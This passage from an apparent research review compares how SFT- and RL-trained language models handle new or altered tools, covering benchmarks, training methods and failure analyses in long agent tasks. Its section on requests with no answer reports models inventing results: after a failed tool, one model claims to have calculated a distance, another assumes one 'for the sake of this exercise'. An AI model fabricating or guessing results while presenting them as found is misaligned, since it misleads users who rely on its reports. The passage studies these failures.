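The price tools return a discounted price, and the model has to work out the full price from a rule in the description. In training, adult tickets cost half the full price and child tickets a fifth. For the test, Lv and colleagues changed one rate at a time to a tenth. The RL-trained model followed the new rule without any loss. The SFT-trained model lost 13 points when the adult rate changed and six when the child rate changed. Price questions make up about a third of the data, so a 13-point loss over the whole test means the model newly failed at least two in five of them.

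One failure shows that the SFT-trained model kept the old rule alongside the new one. The tool returned a discounted price of 18.8, so at the new rate of 0.1 the full price was 188. The model stated the new rate correctly, but wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 was 94, which is the answer for 0.2, the rate it had learned for child tickets.

Both trained models did badly when the loop of tools ran backwards. A name now led to a phone number, a phone number to coordinates, and coordinates to a name. Starting from a place's name, finding its phone number took one call instead of two, while finding its coordinates took two instead of one. The tool descriptions explained the new connections, but both models often acted as if the old ones still existed. Accuracy fell to 39.7% for the SFT-trained model and 43.6% for the RL-trained model. At 200, 400 and 600 training steps, the SFT-trained model scored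 between 13% and 17%, below the 20% it scored before training.

It is unclear why it suddenly recovered by step 800. The paper's summary table also lists the final SFT loss as 28% of the original accuracy, whereas the detailed results imply 52%. The loss is substantial by either figure, but its exact size is uncertain.

Applying the earlier formula to the detailed results gives the share of its improvement that each model kept. With the order of the steps reversed, the share was about 37% after SFT and 38% after RL. In the medical setting, where every tool and request changed but the loop stayed the same, it was 61% after SFT and 98% after RL. The improvement from RL therefore didn't depend on names or subject matter, as long as the steps came in the familiar order.

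The medical test was easy, however, because each of its twelve tools had an exact counterpart in training. For example, a tool for looking up a vaccine price matched one for looking up a child's ticket price. Unseen tools in real use rarely match familiar ones this closely, so 98% is probably near the best case.

### Ignored messages and requests with no answer

A tool can also change while the model is using it. Lv and colleagues tested this by having a tool return an error message that said it was no longer available and named a replacement. The RL-trained model almost always switched to the replacement, and its accuracy hardly fell (89%). The SFT-trained model scored 57% and often continued with its original plan, as if the error message were a normal result.

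In a similar test, a tool returned a message that one of its settings had changed, along with the new value. The researchers scored how quickly the model corrected its call, from 1 for an immediate correction down to 0. Depending on the tool, scores were between 0.65 and nearly 1 before training, between 0.86 and 1 after RL, and between 0 and 0.04 after SFT. The original model could already follow such a message, and SFT almost entirely removed that ability.

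Both models had difficulty with less explicit messages. When a tool reported an error without suggesting an alternative, although one was available, accuracy averaged 55% after SFT and 68% after RL. When the tool returned an empty result with no error, the averages were 55% and 63%.

Some requests could not be completed, either because the user had left out essential information or because a necessary tool had failed with no substitute. The correct response was to say so. In the cases with a failed tool, the model did this 12.2% of the time before training and 0.2% after SFT. In one case, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and the SFT-trained model reported that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

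The RL-trained model refused some of these requests, but too few. It typically identified the failure and then guessed anyway. In one response, it reported that the distance tool was unavailable and assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". A user who read the whole reply would learn that the number was a guess, but one who saw only the final number would be misled as badly as by the invented calculation.

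### Why SFT and RL fail differently

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. In SFT, the model imitates successful trajectories in which every result confirms that the previous call was right. It can reproduce them without reading error messages, because they contain none. It can also learn to write a particular tool name whenever a request mentions adult tickets, because that name is always correct. In RL, the model makes its own mistakes. Ignoring an error message usually leads to a wrong answer and a lower reward, so training favours reading what the tool returns.

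The RL reward gave 80% of its weight to the correct answer and 20% to the format. Every training task had a correct answer, so a guess could occasionally earn the larger part of the reward, but a refusal never could. The model therefore never trained on a task where admitting failure was the best outcome.

This account fits the results, but the experiment can't separate it from two other explanations. First, the RL-trained model encountered errors during training and the SFT-trained model didn't, so the difference may come more from the data than from the method. Adding disturbed trajectories to the SFT data removed most of the losses, which supports this explanation. Second, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, was 30 times higher in SFT, so the SFT-trained model may have changed more and lost more of its general abilities.

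The RL-trained model was more sensitive to the wording of requests than the SFT-trained model. Surrounding a request with polite, irrelevant text lowered accuracy from 91% to 61% after RL, but only from 82% to 75% after SFT. Rephrasing the request more casually or indirectly lowered accuracy by 17 points after RL and four after SFT. An RL-trained model may therefore adapt well to a new tool but still fail because of how a real user phrases a request.

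These results come from one 7B model and a small, artificial set of tools. Some results also suggest that the tests differed in unintended ways. After 200 steps of SFT, for example, accuracy was 66% on the unchanged test and 85% on the test with irrelevant text, which should have been harder. The main patterns remained when Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, and retrained both models, but the other eleven tools were still simulated.

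### Larger models

Results on RoTBench suggest that when tool names are distorted, larger models lose about as many points as the original ToolLLaMA, though they start from a higher level. Under heavy noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success at choosing the right tool falls from 77% to 59%, Qwen2.5-32B's from 80% to 60%, and ToolLLaMA's from 69% to 49%. GPT-4o also loses 20 points.

When filling in values under heavy noise, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet keep about two-thirds of their scores on the clean tasks, while the original ToolLLaMA and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keep about half. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the right tool 76% of the time without special training, compared with 49% for the older GPT-3.5. Scale and better general training therefore seem to reduce these failures but not eliminate them.

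GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the evidence on newer models is more about recovering from errors than about using new tools. Most of the failures in Microsoft's 2026 tests began with an error or a failed lookup that the model didn't recover from. Both Qwen models had similar difficulty with uninformative errors, but the Microsoft results don't show that the newer models had memorised particular tools.

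Current models may still perform better with familiar tools. Anthropic, for example, has optimised Claude on fixed descriptions of common tools. A developer could measure how much Claude depends on these descriptions by running the same file-editing tasks twice, once with the standard descriptions and once with new names and parameters for the same functions.

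## Which kinds of training carry over to new tools?

Training carries over to new tools mainly when the model can't rely on memorised names and routines during practice, or when it learns to find out how a tool works before depending on it. More ordinary practice helps less, and can make a model worse at using unfamiliar tools. The gains are hard to compare across studies because a "new" tool can be anything from a renamed copy of a familiar one to a service that other people built.

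### Changing the tools around a request

GenTool, by He and colleagues, is designed to stop models from tying a request to one particular tool. They took 800 requests that each need a single tool and had GPT-4o write weaker versions of the tools in the same format. If the original returned an hourly forecast, the weaker version might return only the day's highest temperature. GPT-4o also wrote ten requests to suit each weaker tool.

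The training examples come in pairs that share a request. In some pairs, the first example has no suitable tool, so the model should answer directly, and the second adds one. In others, the first has only a weaker tool and the second adds a better one. The right answer changes while the request stays the same, so a model that has memorised which tool goes with which request will get one example in each pair wrong.

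Before writing a call, the model also has to rank the available tools and the option of answering directly, then call the tool it ranked first. Adding the ranking to the pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in choosing the right tool from 84% to 90%, and Mistral-7B's from 69% to 80%.

Most of the benefit is on familiar requests. The table gives the average gain in tool choice over the best alternative training.

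| Request | Tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 34.1 points |
| Seen | Unseen | 18.4 points |
| Unseen | Seen | 3.2 points |
| Unseen | Unseen | 2.8 points |

In the tests with familiar requests, the model had already practised each request with a weaker tool or with none, so much of the gain comes from undoing a habit that the training data had created. When both the request and the tool were new, the gain was 2.8 points, though the model had trained on a weaker version of the tool. That gain is relative to training on one example from each pair, so it measures the benefit of complete pairs, not the overall effect of training.

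He and colleagues also trained models only on the examples related to the test's requests and tools. Most of these examples paired a request with a weaker tool or none. After this training, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 12%. This fits their conclusion that models memorise tools more than they understand them. Each of their tests needs only one tool, and the largest model they trained has eight billion parameters.

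In *MetaToolAgent*, Fang, Mayer and colleagues (2026) kept the correct tool for each request the same and varied the alternatives. They wrote 155 tools for seven settings, such as office work and mobile apps, and collected 9,377 question-answer pairs. For each request, their program draws several random sets of other tools and adds the correct tool to each. The model trains on all these sets together until it stops improving on that request, then moves to the next.

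Fang and colleagues call this meta-learning, which means training a model to get better at learning new tasks. Meta-learning usually adjusts the model based on how well it does on tasks held back from the first stage of learning. The paper's equations include this adjustment, but its algorithm does not. In practice, the method looks much like supervised fine-tuning with reshuffled alternatives.

The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 13 of 16 comparisons across four models and four test sets, and did worse in the other three. The average gain was 1.8 points, or 4 points when all the alternatives came from the same setting and so were easier to confuse. Fang and colleagues present these as gains on unseen tools but do not explain which tools they kept out of training. Ordinary fine-tuning already scored between 79% and 97%, which would be unsurprising if the test tools had appeared in the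 training data.

### Adding faults to the practice data

The SFT-trained model that Lv and colleagues tested on altered tools had learned only from trajectories in which everything worked. They tried to repair this with perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which replaces 30% of the clean trajectories with altered ones. The alterations are of three kinds:

- Some change the names and descriptions of tools.
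- Some insert an unexpected message, such as a notice that a tool has been replaced, followed by a call that responds to it correctly.
- Some insert an error that the model can't get around, followed by a refusal.

Lv and colleagues then repeated some of their hardest tests. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the unchanged test. The last column shows how often the model refused when a necessary tool had failed and had no substitute.

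| Training data | Familiar name, new function | Message naming a replacement | Order of tools reversed | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Changed names only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| Unexpected messages only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Unrecoverable errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

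Each alteration mainly fixes the failure it resembles. For example, training the model to recover from errors barely helped it learn when to give up. The exception is changing the tools' names, which also helped when their order was reversed, even though the renamed examples didn't include a new order. A model that can't rely on names has to read the descriptions, which explain the new connections. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the loss with clean data.

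Adding refusals to the training data doesn't seem to have made the model refuse too often, since its accuracy on the solvable tests stayed within 10% of the baseline.

The comparison shows that a 7B model can learn to cope when familiar tools change. It is weaker evidence about new tools, because the practice messages included notices of replaced tools, the same change tested in the second column, and because it leaves out the medical setting, where every tool was new.

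### Trying a tool before relying on it

In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method called ToolMaster to train models to try out unfamiliar tools before starting a task. Given the umbrella question, such a model might first call `get_forecast` for any city to see which date format it accepts and what the result looks like. It would then begin the task with that result in its context.

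The training has two stages. First, DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model, wrote trajectories for 1,500 ToolBench requests. It tested the tools before solving each task and corrected its own mistakes. The smaller model learned to imitate the successful trajectories through SFT. It then practised on 800 more requests with RL, earning one point for the right format and one for a correct answer. Testing the tools earns no points in itself, so the model has to learn when testing helps.

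Gao and colleagues tested the result on two benchmarks from outside ToolBench. TMDB requires precise calls to a film database, and ToolHop contains questions that require several tools in sequence. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 16.7% |
| SFT on ordinary successful trajectories | 65% | 27.4% |
| SFT with the ToolLLM method | 68% | 34.0% |
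| RL with the ToolRL method | 67% | 32.5% |
| RL in automatically built environments (FTRL) | 56% | 29.1% |
| ToolMaster | 86% | 37.4% |

All four other methods improved the model's results on ToolHop, but none helped on TMDB. Practice in combining tools seems to have carried over, but practice in calling particular tools did not make the model better at reading a new interface. The TMDB scores are all whole percentages, which suggests the test had about 100 tasks. With so few tasks, only the 13-point fall and the 17-point gain are clearly more than chance.

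The advantage shrinks with a newer base model. Qwen3-8B scored 79% on TMDB and 38.6% on ToolHop without this training, and ToolMaster raised those scores to 82% and 45.0%. Better general training had already taught the newer model part of what the older one learned from the trials.

To measure how much the trials contributed, Gao and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B in the same way but left the trial-and-correction behaviour out of its SFT data. This copy scored 61.5% on a stabilised version of ToolBench, compared with 66.4% for the full version. On ToolHop, the copy without trials used tools more often when their documentation resembled that of the training tools. The full version used familiar and unfamiliar tools about equally often, and its advantage was larger on questions that needed an unfamiliar tool.

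Practice calls take time, and some are unsafe. A practice call to a refund tool, unlike one to a weather service, may send someone money. Gao and colleagues recommend testing tools that change data in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system.

### Following a rationale and writing one

When Chen and colleagues put human-written reasoning in the prompt, their model solved more than half of the cases it had failed. This shows that a model can use a good rationale, but not that it can write one, as it would have to for a new tool, where nobody else will supply it. For the umbrella question, a human-written rationale might explain that the tool needs the year first, so the date should be 2026-12-08. The model then only has to copy that date into the call.

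The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $g$ be the chance that the model writes a correct rationale by itself, $a$ its success rate with a correct rationale and $b$ its success rate with a faulty one. Its overall success rate is

$$s = g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

The experiment sets $g$ to 1 and so measures only $a$. If $a$ were 55%, $b$ were zero and the model found the right rationale one time in ten, it would solve 5.5% of these cases unaided. Training for generalisation would have to raise $g$, but Chen and colleagues did no training in this experiment.

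A stricter version would supply a rationale for a different tool that shows how to check a date format without revealing the value needed. It would also include cases the model originally got right, since extra text in the prompt can introduce errors as well as fix them.

### What reinforcement learning carries over

Lv and colleagues found that a model trained with RL kept nearly all its improvement when every tool changed but the steps stayed the same. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger change in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five text-based environments, then tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game, ALFWorld sets household tasks and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The environments differ in subject,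 in the actions they allow and in the feedback they give.

Within one environment, RL generalised well from easy tasks to hard ones. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The model's results across environments were much weaker.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
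| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, so about 8% of the improvement carried over. For the 3B model, about 7% carried over. These shares are rough because the environments differ in difficulty. Across both models, the score in a new environment fell in 12 of 40 cases.

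Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain, raising the model's WebShop score by 18 points, because the two environments share a search skill. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into WebShop's search bar. Afterwards, it searched for the important details.

The largest loss was also on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell 18 points after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

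RL was better at teaching a model an additional environment than at preparing it for one it had not trained on. When the 7B model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed. A developer who can build a practice version of a new system may therefore get better results by training the model on it than by relying on transfer from other environments.

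### Practice with two thousand real tools

If skill carries over best between similar tools, one response is to train on so many tools that most new ones resemble one in the training data. In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected more than 200,000 records of models using tools. Many of the tools were real services connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. They then looked for pairs of neighbouring calls in which the second depended on the first. In the umbrella example, the forecast call depends on the calendar call because the calendar supplied the city. Other pairs are linked because both calls affect the same object, or because the first call failed and a different one then succeeded.

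These links form a map of 2,042 tools in 804 environments, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. To create a task, a program follows the links, runs each tool in turn and steps back when one fails. Kimi K3, a large open model, turns the finished chain into a request that doesn't mention the tools or their order. Dong and colleagues keep the task only if the chain passes automatic checks when they rerun it from the start. Most of the links represent values that pass from one tool to the next, which the self-written tasks of Tool-R0 excluded.

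They used 34,376 of the resulting trajectories for SFT and tested the models on seven benchmarks built by other groups. The average score rose from 7.2 to 19.6 for Qwen3-8B, from 23.0 to 41.0 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and from 44.6 to 56.6 for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. After training, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 5 and outscored Kimi K3, the model that wrote the training trajectories, which averaged 49.7. A further stage of RL added about two points to the 35B model's score.

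The gains appear on tests built by others and in models far larger than the 7B ones used in most of this research. It is less clear whether they appear on unseen tools. Dong and colleagues removed training records that shared a task, a sequence of calls or a starting state with a test, but they report no such filter for individual tools. A model could therefore have practised with the same email or spreadsheet tool that a benchmark uses, but for different tasks.

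One experiment tested whether the benefit depends on how closely the training environments resemble the benchmarks. A model trained on the half of the environments most relevant to a benchmark did about as well as one trained on a random half, with differences of at most 1.7 points on four benchmarks. But a random half still contains, on average, half of those most relevant environments, so training on the least relevant half would have been a better test.

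The number of training environments matters. Without training, the 35B model scored 8.2% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Training on a sixteenth of the environments raised this to only 9.2%, but training on an eighth raised it to 33.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute the jump to new connections between environments, though the larger set may also have happened to include tools much like those in the test. Training on a sixteenth of the data, presumably spread over all the environments, gave 25.2%, so the variety of environments seems to matter more than the amount of data.

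The same procedure can make a benchmark harder by adding outside tools and lengthening the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.2% on AutomationBench and 26.3% on the harder version. Because the tools and task length changed together, these scores don't show how much of the drop came from the added tools.

### When the tool set grows after training

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only what the agent can use to complete them. It arranges 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks into 17 sequences of three to six stages. Each stage adds tools, skills (written procedures the model can look up) or helper agents (specialists a lead agent can delegate to). The most commonly needed ones come first. A task first appears when everything it requires is available, and it returns at later stages, when the agent has more options to choose from.

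In the simplest version, each stage starts with a fresh agent that has the same model weights and no memory of earlier stages. If the agent does worse on an old task, the likely cause is the larger set of options. Ke and colleagues call this harness-induced forgetting.

They measure it with relative backward transfer, which compares performance on earlier tasks before and after the set grows. If $P_{i,i}$ is the performance on a group of tasks at stage $i$, when the group first appears, and $P_{t,i}$ is the performance on the same group at a later stage $t$, the relative change is

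$$\frac{P_{t,i} - P_{i,i}}{P_{i,i}}$$

Backward transfer summarises these changes over the earlier groups. If an agent first solves 40 of the 100 tasks in a group and later solves 26 of the 100, the change is −35%, although its success rate has fallen by 14 percentage points. The measure covers the whole group, so newly solved tasks offset those the agent no longer solves.

The project page for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* lists a maximum loss of 34.7%, which occurred when the benchmark added helper agents, not tools, on tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. The paper's overview reports drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents. The 46.4% drop is larger than the project page's maximum, so the two figures must come from different calculations, but helper agents caused the largest drop in both. A lead agent in these tests can't use any tools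 itself and has to pick the right specialists and coordinate them, which is a different problem from reading an unfamiliar tool description.

Individual results are also likely to be noisy, because the benchmark has only 1,510 test examples across its 17 sequences. That is about 89 per sequence, and a group that enters at one stage typically has only 15 to 30 examples. The largest loss among many small groups will tend to overstate the usual loss. The 12.1% drop for tools is a better guide to what happens when a company keeps adding services to an assistant, but it covers only additions, because nothing in these sequences is removed or changes its function.

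Ke and colleagues also let agents carry memories, prompts or learned skills from one stage to the next, with inconsistent benefits. One memory method raised the success rate with tools to 38.6% on the business tasks, but on Agents' Last Exam most methods did about as well as no memory or worse. Methods that preserved old abilities often made the agent slower to use new ones, since a note about which tool is best at stage one may be wrong by stage three.

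## What goes wrong inside a long task?

The most common failure in a long task is acting as if a needed fact, already seen, had never appeared. Chen and colleagues found this in over 70% of the failures they labelled by hand. In a 2026 study of a newer model, it appeared in between a third and two-thirds of failures, depending on the test. Other failures begin when a model expects the wrong result from a tool call, or keeps to a plan that feedback has ruled out. These errors often occur together, so the published shares are rough. The best evidence on models from 2026 is about keeping to a ruled-out plan, because researchers can block a tool and watch what the model does next.

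### One task in six calls

Suppose a user asks an assistant to create a folder called `final` inside her `drafts` folder, move `report.txt` into it, rename the file to `budget.txt` and show her its last line. The assistant can do this in six calls to tools that work like Unix commands: `cd` changes the current directory, `mkdir` creates a folder, `mv` moves or renames a file, and `tail` shows the end of one.

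| Call | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cd("drafts")` | Current directory is now `drafts` |
| 2 | `mkdir("final")` | Folder created |
| 3 | `mv("report.txt", "final")` | File moved into the folder |
| 4 | `cd("final")` | Current directory is now `drafts/final` |
| 5 | `mv("report.txt", "budget.txt")` | File renamed |
| 6 | `tail("budget.txt", 1)` | "Total: £4,180" |

A model that forgets a key clue might skip call 4. It is then still in `drafts` when it tries to rename `report.txt`, and the tool returns an error saying that no such file exists, because the model moved the file one call earlier. In a session of fifty calls, the move might be forty calls back.

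A model might skip call 2 and run `mv("report.txt", "final")`, wrongly expecting the command to create the folder. Since there is no folder of that name, `mv` renames the file to `final` and reports no error. The mistake becomes apparent only at call 4, when `cd("final")` fails because `final` is a file.

For the third error, suppose `drafts` already contains last year's report, in a file called `final`. Call 2 returns an error because the name is taken, so the original plan can't work. The model should choose another name or ask the user. If it carries on with call 3, `mv` overwrites last year's report.

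### What the hand-labelling found

Chen and colleagues labelled failures on 200 examples from BFCL's multi-turn part, on which they report an accuracy of 6.88% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 47.62% for GPT-4o. In their introduction, they attribute over 70% of failures to missing clues. They later give the share for each type of failure, but call the types only I, II and III, without defining the numbers in the text. Only Type III has a share that large, which suggests that it is missing clues. The text describes missing clues first, expectations second and planning third, so the numbering seems to run in reverse, with planning as Type I and expectations as Type II.

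The last two columns below multiply each share by the model's failure rate, to estimate how often the error occurs across all tasks.

| Error | Share of Llama's failures | Share of GPT-4o's failures | Llama, all tasks | GPT-4o, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key clue | 77.2% | 71.1% | about 72% | about 37% |
| Wrong expectation | 27.5% | 19.4% | about 26% | about 10% |
| Poor planning or replanning | 8.8% | 30.1% | about 8% | about 16% |

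The shares add up to 113.5% for Llama and 120.6% for GPT-4o, so some failures have more than one label. If every failure has at least one label, then between 7% and 13.5% of Llama's failures and between 10% and 21% of GPT-4o's have more than one.

GPT-4o forgets clues and misjudges results at most about half as often as Llama, but fails at planning about twice as often. A likely reason is that Llama usually fails before planning matters. A model that loses track of its directory at the second call never gets far enough to need to change its plan. The estimates for all tasks are rough, because the accuracies probably come from the full set of 800 tasks rather than the labelled sample.

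The planning label is also broader than the third error in the file example. It covers models that have no plan, can't turn a general strategy into steps, or fail to adapt. The paper illustrates it with a flight booking whose steps are in reverse order, an error that needn't involve ignored feedback. The 30.1% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4o kept to a plan after feedback had ruled it out.

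The other two labels are hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues' example of a wrong expectation is a model that can't work out its current directory after two operations. The same mistake could count as a missing clue, since the directory follows from the two operations in the history. Chen and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed on a label.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that in BFCL's fourth version, a multi-turn task passes only if every turn passes. In half of the tasks, one turn lacks a function or a value, and the model is supposed to ask for it. The scoring software skips that turn. If the model guesses instead of asking, its call still runs and changes the simulated system, and the error may show up only in a later turn. If the third version, which Chen and colleagues used, works the same way, some failures that look like forgetting may have started with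 a guess. The 4,096-token input cap could also have removed early facts from Llama's input, though GPT-4o probably ran without it.

### Stating the fact just before the action

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models could use a clue if someone pointed it out. For each failed case, they added the critical information to the prompt just before the model acted. In one file-system task, they added the line "You are in the /root directory." With these hints, Llama solved 52.4% of the cases it had failed, and GPT-4o solved 60.9%.

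If the hints had caused no new failures on tasks the models already solved, overall accuracy would have risen to about 56% for Llama and 80% for GPT-4o. These gains make it unlikely that most of the failures happened because the models could not write the call. GPT-4o could use the directory when it appeared next to the decision, even though the conversation already stated or implied it. A model may therefore fail to act on a fact that is already in its history.

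But the people who wrote the hints knew how each attempt had failed. They picked the one fact that mattered from the conversation and supplied it at the right moment. An agent working alone would have to do both. The human-written rationales in Chen and colleagues' generalisation experiment had the same weakness, because they replaced the step the model found hardest.

Some hints went beyond past facts, because the annotators also wrote down the likely outcomes of actions. A hint that `mv` will rename the file if no folder exists comes close to giving the next call. The results combine both kinds of hint, so we can't take the 60.9% as the share of failures due to forgetting. The paper also doesn't report a comparison with an irrelevant hint of similar length, which would show how many failures disappear just because the prompt changed.

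Even with this help, many failures remained. Missing clues appeared in 77.2% of Llama's failures, but the hints corrected only 52.4% of its failures. If the two figures describe the same set of failures, the hints did not correct at least 32% of those with missing clues. For GPT-4o, the minimum is about 14%.

### Facts overlooked and facts never looked up

A model can miss a fact it needs because it overlooked it or because it never looked for it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases, focusing on writes, the actions that change something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. A model is ready for a write when its context contains the right tool, the argument values and any constraints, and the write contradicts none of them. The paper calls a failure incomplete if the necessary information never entered the context, and overlooked if the information is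 there but the write contradicts it.

In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order without ever opening the cart, it buys those items too, and the failure is classed as "incomplete". If the agent displayed the cart ten steps earlier and still ordered everything, the failure is classed as "overlooked". Reminding a model of its history can prevent only overlooked failures, because in an incomplete failure the history doesn't contain the information the agent needed.

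Jiang and colleagues sampled 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks, AppWorld and ALFWorld. AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including email, shopping and payments. ALFWorld is the text-based household environment that Xi and colleagues also used.

| Cause | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Incomplete | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
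| Other | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The samples are small, and ten out of 30 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The failures were also labelled differently. For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read each attempt and chose the main cause. For ALFWorld, a script applied fixed rules that defined an overlooked fact broadly, including any case where the agent saw the required object but never picked it up, or picked it up but never put it in the right place. Some of those agents may have remembered the object but done the task in the wrong order, which Chen and colleagues would have called a planning error. The AppWorld figures are therefore better evidence on forgetting, and they show the two kinds of missing information to be about equally common.

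On AppWorld, agents often assumed the contents of a file or note without reading it. Others stopped too early. One agent, asked to delete a payment card everywhere, deleted it in one application and never checked whether the others stored it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts more often when many steps separate the fact from the write, or when the fact is in a long reply full of irrelevant fields.

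### Checking each write against the evidence

The paper's method, ACCORD, tries to close both gaps. Before a write runs, the harness pauses the agent and sends the proposed write, the instruction and the history to a second model. The second model searches the history for relevant facts and may make read-only calls. In AppWorld, it then approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the main agent sees the evidence and proposes a new action. ACCORD also adds a short passage to the main agent's instructions, telling it to explore first and to inspect contents instead of guessing.

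The comparison below is with a standard agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed.

| Model and test | Standard agent | With ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, AppWorld normal | 63.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, AppWorld challenge | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, AppWorld normal | 88.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, AppWorld challenge | 73.4% | 84.2% |
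| Qwen3.5-27B, AppWorld normal | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, AppWorld challenge | 63.1% | 69.8% |

Much of the gain comes from the added instructions. On the challenge tasks, the instructions alone raised GPT-5-mini's score from 42.0% to 60.4%, and checking every write added only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the checks another 6.0. GPT-5-mini could therefore gather and use much more of the relevant information than it did by default. Without the instruction to inspect contents, surveying the environment at the start did not improve the score on the normal tasks, which went from 63.7% to 61.9%.

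Asking the model to criticise its own proposed writes, without new evidence, lowered the scores slightly. In those attempts, Jiang and colleagues often saw the model reject a sound action because of a false assumption about the environment. More reasoning alone won't correct a mistaken belief about what is in the cart.

ACCORD works differently in ALFWorld. It resembles Chen and colleagues' hint experiment, except that no human picks the hint. Before each action, the second model describes the current state (where the agent is, what it is carrying and what it has seen), and the main agent chooses its action again. Three models each solved eight more of the 109 tasks this way. GPT-5-mini went from 77 to 85, Qwen3.5-27B from 88 to 96, and the small Qwen3.5-9B from 36 to 44.

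These gains amount to 25%, 38% and 11% of the tasks that the three models had failed, compared with 52% and 61% for the human-written hints. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, and the second model can also look for new facts. Still, the lower figures fit the suspicion that the human-written hints helped partly because their writers knew what had gone wrong.

The checks add substantial overhead. By its tenth write on the normal tasks, GPT-5-mini had made about 40 read calls with ACCORD and 24 without it, and the second model must also process the history for every check.

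### Predicting what a call will do

An accurate expectation depends on knowing the current state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives a formal account of the prediction. Simplified to a finite number of states, the probability of seeing result $o$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(o \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} \Omega(o \mid s')\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

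Here $T$ is the probability that the action leads to the new state $s'$, and $\Omega$ is the probability that the tool then returns $o$. In the file example, $T$ describes what `mv` does to the files and $\Omega$ describes the message it returns. A language model has only a context $c(s)$, a partial description of the state $s$, and has to predict the result from that.

A model can therefore make a wrong prediction for two reasons. It may misunderstand the action, for example by believing that `mv` creates folders, or it may understand `mv` but not know that `final` doesn't exist. In the second case, a missing clue leads to a wrong expectation, which would explain some of the overlap in Chen and colleagues' labels. This case is more likely in real systems, because the full state of a company's database is too large to fit into a prompt, and whoever selects the context in advance may leave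 out a record the result depends on.

Most direct measurements of this skill cover one step at a time. In its review of earlier work, *WMLLM* (2026) reports that language models can predict the effects of actions well over short horizons, but less reliably and consistently over long ones. This matches the file example, where predicting the effect of one `cd` is easy but keeping track of the directory after several is hard.

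What counts as a correct prediction also depends on the environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests next-state prediction on 512 unseen samples from ALFWorld and 512 from τ²-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user. After training, the model predicted the meaning of an ALFWorld observation and left out details such as item numbers. For the simulated user, it considered several possible replies before settling on one. An agent that expects a single exact reply from a person will often be wrong, even if it understands the task well.

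A prediction also has to affect what the model does next. If an agent asks for a refund status and receives an unrelated word such as "tuna", even a vague expectation should be enough for it to reject the result. *PlanBench-XL* includes faults of this kind, and strong models often accepted the faulty results.

### Planning with 1,665 tools

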